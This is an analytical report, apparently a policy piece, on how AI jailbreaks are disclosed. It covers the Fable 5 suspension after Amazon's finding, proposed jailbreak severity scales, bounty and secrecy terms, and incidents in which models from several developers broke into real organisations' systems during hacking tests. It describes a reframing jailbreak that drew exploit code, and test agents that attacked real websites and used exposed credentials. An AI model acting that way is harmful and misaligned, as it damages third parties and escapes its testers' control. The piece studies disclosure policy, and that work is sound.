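Jassy's call with the White House was about something else, but according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he mentioned the jailbreak and officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. He told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other developers' models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. It did not report what the companies said, so the government may have had more information than Amazon's finding.

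The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. The source on Anthropic's side said the 1 p.m. caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. Herrera and Nolan's source said the company had received no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as such a threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls were about the jailbreak and nobody used the phrase "national security threat".

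The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records the shutdown using a script that queried the model about once a minute and got its first error at 9.59 p.m.

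Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by that Sunday. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told them the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers behind it were never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

### How serious was it?

The researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. When it refused to review the code for security problems, they presented the job as ordinary repair work. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak that had found a few minor flaws that were already public.

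Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers' request was the kind defenders make every day, not a bypass. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

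That verdict looks slightly too generous. Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and the company lists exploit development among the things its safeguards should block. Moussouris described scripts for testing repairs. These may be the same code, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack. Even if the result was harmless, a safeguard seems to have let through something Anthropic meant it to stop.

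Anthropic's better argument is that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It says less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It lists eight, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, took a similar view. According to GeekWire, he told the Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

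The comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but it is weaker evidence of what the same approach could do with harder material. Known and planted flaws are a sensible way to test whether a safeguard fails, but many models can find them. An attacker would want flaws nobody had found, which a Mythos-class model is better at finding. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to such models. That could mean that other safeguards would have stopped a more ambitious attempt, or that the researchers didn't make one.

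An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Someone who believes that would find a small hole in a very capable model's safeguards more alarming than identical output from a weaker model. But officials have offered little evidence that this hole led to anything dangerous. Anthropic says that the order contained no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence as of 12 June.

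The White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest on-the-record explanation. In a post on X, summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Unnamed senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort.

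Semafor's unnamed sources also said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Evidence of real attacks would have justified acting very quickly, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Officials also had older grievances. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos recipients after the government approved the first 111, and officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a contract dispute. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order. Even so, the same report about another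 company's model might not have led to the same result.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Their view that defenders need these tools deserves weight, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so we can't determine from the letter how serious the finding was.

The government's own testers have the best claim to neutrality. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US centre that tests advanced models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so praise for the old safeguards would be awkward for the department. However, the wording is Anthropic's, and general praise for the safeguards doesn't establish whether this jailbreak was dangerous.

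### What the fix changed

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and responses and stops those it flags as risky. The company says this classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

Anthropic admits that, as she said, the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so an attacker blocked by the new safeguard on this kind of task loses very little. If Anthropic is right about severity, the fix did more to satisfy the government than to protect software.

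Separate testing suggests that Fable 5's safeguards are good overall. FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that Gleave leads, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after Fable 5's return, reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

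### Was telling the government a defection?

There is no public sign that Amazon had agreed to keep this finding from the government. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but its published rules cover information that members receive, and Amazon's researchers made this discovery themselves. Amazon is also a partner in Glasswing, whose terms were loosened in May to let partners take findings to regulators. Those terms may not extend to Fable 5, but they make it hard to argue that Amazon broke an accepted rule by telling officials privately.

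A stronger complaint is that Amazon acted too soon. Anthropic could have had the report for at most two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent, and probably had it for less. Nobody could have expected it to retrain and test a classifier in that time. Kahn wrote on 15 June that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

The argument for acting quickly is that Fable 5 was already on the market, so anyone who found the same wording could have used it immediately. The fix took up to 18 days even with the government pressing for it. When a model is unreleased, a finder can wait for the fix with little risk to the public. Early notice would also have let officials warn banks or power companies if the finding had turned out to be serious.

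The government may also have asked for Amazon's feedback on the new model. Politico attributed this claim to an unnamed source familiar with the company's discussions, and Amazon said only that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" on security risks. Nolan could not establish whether the researchers ran their tests because of such a request. If they did, Amazon was acting partly as the government's adviser, and it would have been strange to withhold the result from the government.

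Developers also have a reason to play down flaws in their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI, but that even with such an established tester they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they'll act. An administration-side source similarly complained to Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic may have been right to dismiss it, but a finder can't rely on the developer alone to decide that.

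Jassy, however, took a technical finding to a cabinet secretary instead of the people best placed to check it, and the order came the next day. CAISI could have tried to reproduce the result over a weekend, but Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI tested anything before the order. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws was still weeks from launch.

The warning seems defensible, but the government's decision to turn it into an order is much harder to defend. Jassy did not issue the order, and Herrera and Nolan could not tell whether he expected one, although he almost certainly knew that Anthropic and the administration were getting on badly. If an independent party had checked the warning before the government acted, the same phone call might have led to a few days of testing and a new classifier while the model kept running.

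Anthropic's attempt to provide such a check went badly. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her might have made matters worse. Even an expert, unpaid reviewer can fail to settle a dispute if one side picked her and the other distrusts her.

Her review also made the technique public by 15 June. This did little harm, because Fable 5 was offline and came back with a classifier aimed at that technique. But as far as anyone knows, Amazon had told only Anthropic and officials about it. Anthropic chose the reviewer, and it isn't clear whether Amazon had agreed to let Anthropic share the report.

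The episode could make both developers and finders more cautious about disclosure. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might discourage developers from being open with the government. A researcher with a minor finding now has to consider that reporting it to officials could cause all users to lose access to a product. Anthropic has promised more openness, saying it will notify the government of significant jailbreaks after investigating them. This leaves Anthropic to decide which ones are significant.

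### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon also offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. The shutdown therefore hurt a company Amazon partly owns and interrupted a product it sells.

Amazon also competes with Anthropic. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it among twelve companies with published safety policies for advanced models. Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026) reported that by December 2026 Amazon's cloud service was offering OpenAI's cybersecurity models as well, with up to $25 million in OpenAI-funded credits. That deal came almost six months later, so it is not evidence of what Jassy wanted in June.

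These interests conflict, and no published evidence shows that any of them influenced the warning. The investment makes a plot to damage Anthropic seem unlikely. But Amazon has declined to discuss its conversations with officials, and a company with so many interests in the outcome should expect questions. An independent check would also have helped Amazon, because fewer people would have needed to trust its motives.

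### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the administration had no agreed way to measure how bad the jailbreak was. Software companies have for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. CJS covers only cybersecurity.

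The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one before. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a human expert or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.
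- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors may raise the resulting level, for example if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

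Anthropic's main descriptions of the scale do not include an official score for the Amazon finding. The scores below are the author's own, based on public accounts of the case.

| Criterion | Evidence | Author's score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | At least eight other models produced the same exploit demonstration, by Anthropic's account | 0 |
| Breadth | Flaws in at least four programs, but one general kind of task | Low, if it counted |
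| Ease of weaponisation | Simple wording, followed by several manual steps | Middling, if it counted |
| Discoverability | Private on 11 June and public by 15 June | Disputable at first, then the maximum, if it counted |

The zero in the first row ends the assessment at CJS-0, which is far too low to justify a worldwide shutdown. But that zero depends on Anthropic's own tests, and on judging the jailbreak by what Amazon's researchers got out of it. A proper test would need someone independent to try the original technique against the original safeguards, on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model could find. If the technique worked, the first score would rise and the other three would count.

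The draft also has a gap in how it scores discoverability. A technique gets zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, and the maximum if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon's technique arguably met both descriptions on 11 June. Because confidential techniques get zero, a leak can suddenly raise a jailbreak's severity even though the model hasn't changed. That is reasonable, since more attackers would know the technique, but it gives developers an incentive to prefer secrecy.

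Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's score can change over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw, in December 2021 would have scored highly because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This works well for one old bug, but a jailbreak's score can also fall to zero because rival models have become more dangerous or because their developers protect them badly, and in those cases the low score is hardly reassuring.

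### From Anthropic's draft to an industry one

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The framework uses essentially the same four criteria under slightly different names, scores each from zero to three, and groups them into severity (how much the jailbreak provides and how widely it works) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use).

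Capability gain is still the main factor in the score, and the Forum measures it against whatever other tools can do at the time. The top score now goes to a jailbreak that makes a model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards at all. This helps with the argument over Fable 5 because it focuses on how much of the underlying model's capability a technique unlocks. The Forum also stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that a developer can ignore it.

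There is some demand for such a scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomed Anthropic's draft as a sign that AI developers had reached a conclusion the software security field reached years ago. The Forum brings in OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners. But the Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on version 1.0 until then.

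With a shared scale, Anthropic and the government would have been arguing about the same questions in June. They would still have needed someone they both trusted to answer the first of them, and Anthropic's draft doesn't specify who.

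## Jailbreak reports from outside researchers: missing channels, secrecy contracts and public posting

Most people who find jailbreaks lack the contacts that let Amazon take its Fable 5 jailbreak straight to Anthropic and then to a cabinet secretary. Suppose a researcher working alone finds a prompt that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to answer detailed questions about biological weapons. She wants all five companies to block it, and she would like to publish something about it afterwards. If she had found a way into other users' accounts, she could probably have used a company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. For a jailbreak, her options depend on the company and the kind of harm the jailbreak allows.

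### Paid reports to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty. It covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear, self-contained fix. Otherwise it invites researchers to apply to private programmes on particular harms.

One of these programmes, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, offered $25,000 in April for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited specialists it already trusted and considered new applicants. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement.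 The April agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) works similarly. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic gives participants the questions and free access to its latest model with the safeguards switched on. Participants may say they took part but may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

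With OpenAI's five-question test, our researcher at least knows what counts as success. Anthropic scores answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. In both programmes, the company with the most to lose from a successful jailbreak decides whether there has been one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let finders appeal to an independent expert. Under their proposal, a developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in its published statistics. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum's new rating framework measures attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not settle an argument about a biology jailbreak.

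If our researcher is turned down or refuses to sign, she can still report a jailbreak to Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that she would have nowhere safe to send one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. For other jailbreaks, the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's software bounty give an email address, though the bounty doesn't pay for them. Under those rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but jailbreaks are outside the programme, so the promise may not apply. Anthropic makes no promise at all on the page with the biology form, so she may never learn what happened to her report.

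### Feedback buttons and an unanswered email

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In its criteria for AI products, Google (2023) also ruled out harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as getting an answer that was already online. That rule alone would not exclude a jailbreak that produced something new and dangerous.

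More broadly, Google objects to paying for jailbreak reports because jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, so it relies on the reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute how long the work takes, and Anthropic's quick response to the Amazon report gives them some support. Even if Google is right that repairs are slow, that is a reason to ask finders for a long embargo and doesn't explain why they should have nowhere to send the details.

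Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button, after which the user can label the response "Offensive/Unsafe" or report that the model took a harmful action. Google sends no receipt and offers no way to track the complaint. The other is a legal form that asks why the material is unlawful in the user's country and warns that Google may not act on it. These tools might be adequate for reporting one bad answer, but neither has a place for a researcher to explain a method that produces thousands.

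She could try an intermediary such as 0DIN, a third-party bounty programme that lists models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and others, but limits which jailbreaks it accepts for some of them. However, an intermediary has no obvious power to make Google or Meta respond.

xAI does give an address for jailbreaks. As of February 2026, its contact page directed software flaws to a bounty paying up to $20,000, and jailbreaks to the safety team's inbox. The page explained how xAI rated software flaws and what it paid for them. It had no equivalent rules for jailbreaks, and no guidance on when a finder could expect an answer or publish.

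Barton-Cooper had already used that inbox in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

This is his account, and xAI may have read the report and fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way of knowing. If he had sent reminders, CERT/CC's rule of thumb would have let him publish after about six weeks. That rule suits software better, because users can at least switch off a product when someone publishes an unfixed flaw in it. Ordinary people can't protect themselves from a stranger who uses xAI's model to plan a chemical attack, so publishing the prompt would mostly have helped the attacker. When Barton-Cooper described the episode in August 2026, he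 left out the method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers keep quiet because they fear being sued. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of a risk might later help someone prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, before withdrawing its support. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, as any company would, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. An unanswered email is also a record, and it might look worse in court than a prompt reply. Fear of liability better explains why a company would never open a reporting channel than why it would open an inbox and not answer.

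Researchers who find jailbreaks also worry about legal action. Asking a model for weapons instructions violates developers' usage policies, and a promise not to sue good-faith researchers may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. Developers can write the promise to cover excluded problems too. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules protected research on model problems that the bounty would not pay for.

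### Who else the researcher may tell

| Channel | What it covers | Who may report | Who grades severity | Publication | Telling other developers or governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | OpenAI | Nondisclosure agreement, no end date given | No exception given |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Anthropic | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent |
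| Anthropic biology form | Universal biology jailbreaks | Anyone | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Anthropic | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Other developers allowed; governments not mentioned |
| Google feedback tools | Individual responses | Any user | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | No channel reported | None | None | None |
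| xAI safety inbox | Jailbreaks and other model safety problems | Anyone | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Suppose OpenAI accepts our researcher and she signs its agreement. Her prompt also works on the other four companies' models, but the published terms don't explicitly allow her to warn those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this legally ambiguous. She would be freer to warn them before signing anything, though only Anthropic has a form meant for what she found.

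OpenAI could share the jailbreak through the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI is not a member, and the researcher might never find out whether OpenAI had told anyone.

Anthropic gives researchers more freedom to share ordinary security flaws. Its responsible disclosure policy asks finders to send a separate report to every AI company that a flaw affects. In its software bounty rules, Anthropic also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. Under the same rules, however, finders may not reveal a flaw to any third party until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. A finder can probably obey both rules for a software flaw by telling each company only about its own product, but this is hard with a jailbreak because the prompt she sends to Google is the same one that works on Claude.

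### The case for secrecy and the case against

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working biology jailbreak is dangerous, and they would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. The test questions also need protection, since a list of what a developer most wants to block could guide someone planning an attack, as could details of the classifiers.

Keeping a jailbreak secret can make sense even after the developer has fixed it, because a small change may get the prompt past the new safeguard, or the same prompt may still work on a competitor's model. But the competitor should hear about it so that it can fix its own model. An agreement that keeps the technique from both the public and the competitor protects users of the first model but leaves users of other models exposed.

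An ordinary embargo usually ends within a few months, but under the biology agreements our researcher may have to stay silent indefinitely. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay. For some researchers, $50,000 or free access to a model is presumably reason enough. Others think the terms are too strict. One commenter on the forum Hacker News, discussing OpenAI's biology bounty, wrote that signing an NDA in this area "is a lot to ask". A few online comments don't show how many capable people stay away, but OpenAI could find out by asking applicants who drop out.

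When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic started a more open programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, send it to other affected developers, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports and covers only Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes those instructions itself.

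Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because the government had just forced it to take Fable 5 offline, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous than biological ones. The timing supports them. A better reason to treat the two differently is that someone can patch a web server after a jailbroken model reveals a flaw in it, but nobody can patch the human body after a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. That justifies withholding more details of a biology jailbreak, perhaps permanently, but it doesn't justify preventing the finder from telling a government or another developer that the jailbreak exists.

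Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that seems reasonable. Prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They could also tell governments, and any other developer whose model had the same weakness. A general description could still reveal something, so the developer and finder would have to agree on the wording. The Microsoft team that studied DNA screening spent more than a year on a similar problem, though a paragraph announcing a jailbreak should be much easier to agree on than a scientific paper.

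### GPT-5.6 Sol: announcing a jailbreak without explaining it

OpenAI has already published an announcement of this kind in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a document describing the model's abilities and testing. It reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in the model. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. *Policy Pulse* quoted the findings without describing the technique.

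The model had been available to a small group of government-vetted partners since 26 June. The White House cleared a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model and published the system card the next day, so the public learned of the jailbreaks on the day it got the model. *Policy Pulse* does not report whether OpenAI had blocked them by then. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks in tests later that month. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards, or FAR.AI may have tried different methods.

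OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that the institute had often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, which might encourage attackers to keep trying. But the institute had privileged access, so an outsider might need much longer. Customers and other governments learned that the safeguards had failed under expert testing, and they could consider this when deciding how far to rely on them.

A participant in OpenAI's biology bounty who found an equally serious jailbreak would need OpenAI's permission to announce it in the same way. The institute's finding also reached the public through OpenAI, but a government body has more influence than a lone researcher if a developer wants to leave something out. OpenAI's system card disclosed the existence, scope and difficulty of a jailbreak while withholding the method, and OpenAI could let bounty participants do the same after a fix.

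*Policy Pulse* considered the finding arguably worse than Amazon's, because these jailbreaks were universal and went beyond identifying flaws. Fable 5 had gone offline, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still launched. It is unclear whether the White House knew of the institute's results when it approved the launch.

### Why some finders post in public

A researcher who gets no answer from a developer may achieve nothing by waiting longer, and if she signs a secrecy agreement, she may never be able to show a future employer her best work. Posting the jailbreak on social media gets her credit immediately and gives the developer a reason to fix it quickly, but it also shows everyone else the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to post on X, though they don't give a number.

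A finder could also sell the jailbreak. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may prefer the black market. Rewards for biology jailbreaks are substantial but lower than the highest rewards for software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI would pay up to that amount for an exceptional software flaw, more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. Higher pay might attract more reports, but it wouldn't help a researcher who mainly objects to permanent silence.

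Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and obtained harmful material about cyberattacks and chemistry. He also posted what he said was the model's system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* relays what Anthropic told the trade publication SecurityWeek. The company said that Fable 5 had not generated some of the outputs and that others contained general information that was already public. It also said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content.

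Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Fable 5 can refuse a request itself, and separate classifiers also check for high-risk material. Someone who talks the model out of refusing may not have bypassed the classifiers. Anthropic counts something as a jailbreak only if it bypasses the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with a high-risk activity. By that standard, a screenshot of the model discussing a forbidden subject is weak evidence of a jailbreak.

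Anthropic's claim that another model wrote some of the answers is plausible, since Fable 5 can hand blocked requests to an older model, and a user could mistake that model's answer for a successful jailbreak. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the reported jailbreak, just as Pliny had an interest in promoting it. Outsiders could not tell from selected screenshots whether the jailbreak had worked. Posting a complete, working method would have made it easier for them to check, but would also have made misuse easier.

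There is no public evidence that a secrecy agreement or an ignored report led Pliny to post. Anthropic already had an email address for reporting jailbreaks, but the published accounts don't show whether he used it. He may have wanted the attention, in which case a better reporting channel might not have changed his mind. But the cyber programme that Anthropic opened the following month would have let him submit the cyber part of his claim for review without giving up the right to publish it later.

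## One testing company, four developers: incidents disclosed weeks apart

Disclosure can also break down because companies keep a finding secret after secrecy has stopped protecting anyone. Starting in April 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. A company called Irregular was running the tests to look for security risks before models were released. It intended the models to attack fictional companies inside a simulation, but the test machines could reach the internet. All four developers knew of the break-ins by about the end of July. Anthropic told the public on 30 July, and Google confirmed its part seven weeks later, after a newspaper asked.

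Irregular says it had fixed its test setup before Anthropic's announcement, so by 30 July nobody needed an embargo to allow time for a fix. The organisations that the models had broken into still needed a private warning so they could change passwords and investigate the intrusions. Once they had been warned, there was much less reason to keep the incidents from the public.

### How the news came out

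The discoveries began with a separate incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that unknown AI agents had hacked it. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

That prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started its review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, and Axios covered it the same day in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

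Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published it on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case that week. Martin's article *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) links to a Wall Street Journal report for Meta's confirmation, so the newspaper may have had the story before Meta said anything.

Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, only after questions from the Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Irregular said the same day that all four developers' cases were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. By Anthropic's own account, however, Anthropic told Irregular.

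| Incident | Developer learned of it | Told those affected | Told a government | Became public | Press report first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Irregular tests | 24 July, from its own review | 27 July; one of three not reached by 30 July | Not stated | 30 July | No |
| OpenAI, Irregular tests | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August | Not stated | 4 August | None known |
| Meta, Irregular tests | Late July, from Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Week of 3 August | Unclear |
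| Google, Irregular tests | Late July, from Irregular | Yes, date not stated | Yes, date not stated | 18 September | Yes |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July, after the victim's announcement | Victim already knew of the hack | Not stated | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | No, the victim spoke first |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | 23 September, by the prime minister | None known |

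For the victims of the Irregular incidents, much of the wait came before anyone knew there was something to disclose. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, about three months before it found them, and Google's date from May. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so a real one is hard to pick out. It put the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Better monitoring, rather than a faster disclosure process, would have shortened this part of the delay.

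### One issue, several break-ins

Irregular wrote that every public disclosure went back to a single test scenario. Its engineers had made up a company name that turned out to belong to a real website, and some models attacked that website. This account matches the cases OpenAI and Meta described, one of Google's, and one of Anthropic's. But Anthropic's other two incidents happened in different scenarios, which also had an internet connection but didn't involve the mistaken name.

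"One issue" therefore describes the fault reasonably well but understates how much happened. Readers of Irregular's August post could not have worked out how many organisations were involved. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), which dates the post to 14 August, noted that it gave no total number of attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the wording made several compromises sound like one. Irregular mentioned a single case of a model moving on to a second website, where it found exposed credentials. Google later described two companies that Gemini had entered using exposed credentials.

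Irregular also said it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until five weeks later. Further down the post, Irregular said only that the timing had let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures, which fits the dates better. A week before the post, Martin had asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not give further details, though it later said it had already told Google by then.

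Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, and a testing company that exposes its customers will probably lose them. But Irregular could have said that the problem affected four customers without naming the fourth.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

OpenAI's other two incidents show that disclosure can depend on whether the victim notices. Hugging Face noticed, and it went public before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI staff did not realise that their models were involved until Hugging Face went public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that by the end of July OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first reported. OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

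On 19 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal for health-spending statistics. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September.

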